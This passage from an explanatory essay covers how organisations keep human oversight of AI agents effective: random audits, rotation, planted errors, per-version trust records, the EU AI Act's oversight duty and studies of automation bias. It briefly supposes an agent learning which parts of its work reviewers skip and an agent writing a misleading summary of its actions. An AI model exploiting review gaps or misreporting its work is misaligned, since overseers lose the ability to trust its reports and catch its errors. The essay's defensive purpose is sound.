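The sample also has to be random. Checking whatever looks suspicious finds more errors per hour, as in the earlier example where the riskiest fifth of the changes contained eight of the ten errors. But it gives no information about the other 80 changes. If an update makes the agent mishandle something that looks routine, the errors among those 80 might rise from two to eight. The engineer would still find the same number of errors in the riskiest fifth and conclude that nothing had changed.

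Jain and colleagues' fact-checking AI had the same problem, since most of its errors were in answers that gave no reason for suspicion. The engineer can read every risky change and a random tenth of the rest, as long as she keeps a separate tally for each group. A program should choose the random ones, because a tired person may well pick short changes.

Random selection also leaves no pattern from which an agent could learn which parts of its work people tend to skip. Mitchell and colleagues propose that auditors also compare an agent's summary of what it did with the raw log of its actions, which can reveal a misleading summary even when the work itself is fine.

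### Rotation, practice and fresh starts

Many of the remaining proposals are for managers. To preserve attention, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work unaided so that someone in the organisation still understands it, which matters if overseeing an AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. Other proposals are to ensure that overseers don't benefit personally when an output is approved, and to drop targets that reward volume, such as one company's goal of doubling its pull requests per engineer.

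Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer noticing that her own judgement has slipped. This is a good argument, but their position paper doesn't test the measures. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new reviewer doesn't know how the agent tends to behave and needs her predecessor's record of its mistakes.

Managers could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews taking less time while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing their behavior to look good on the measure. A reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can leave the window open longer.

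In science, a team can commit to its decisions before seeing the results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for social science in which a researcher approves the AI's choices before seeing the estimates they produce. This should prevent outcome bias, because nobody can choose a method because they like its result. However, the paper doesn't measure how the approval steps affected researchers' thinking.

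Trust also has to be rebuilt when the model or the task changes. An organisation could keep a separate record for each version and each kind of work, and check everything at first. If the error rate after an update is 10% and the engineer catches 75% of errors, 39 thorough checks would give her a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the model is updated monthly and she has 50 changes to check each month, she would spend most of her time on these initial checks and could never confirm a low error rate.

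An AI can repeat old work in a way that a colleague can't, so the company could keep several hundred past tasks with thorough tests and run each new version on all of them before anyone relies on it. This would catch a general decline quickly, but the engineer would still need to audit random samples of new work to look for failures in situations that the old tasks don't include.

### The legal duty to stay aware

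Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues also list being able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but that year EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

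There is only weak evidence that knowing an AI can be wrong is enough to keep trust in line with its reliability. The students who talked to the chatbot had read that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but without feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong still talked 48% of them out of a right answer. Jain and colleagues warned their fact-checkers in several places, and Dissanayake and colleagues told programmers that code could pass its checks and still be wrong, but both the fact-checkers and the programmers missed many errors. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), about bias among forensic mental health experts, argues that self-awareness is not enough and that experts need structured procedures imposed from outside.

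Everyone in those experiments got the warning, so the results can't show how people would have done without it. It may have helped a little. But the results do show that people who know about the problem can still accept a large share of an AI's errors. An organisation that wants evidence that its overseers are effective will have to measure how many errors they catch.
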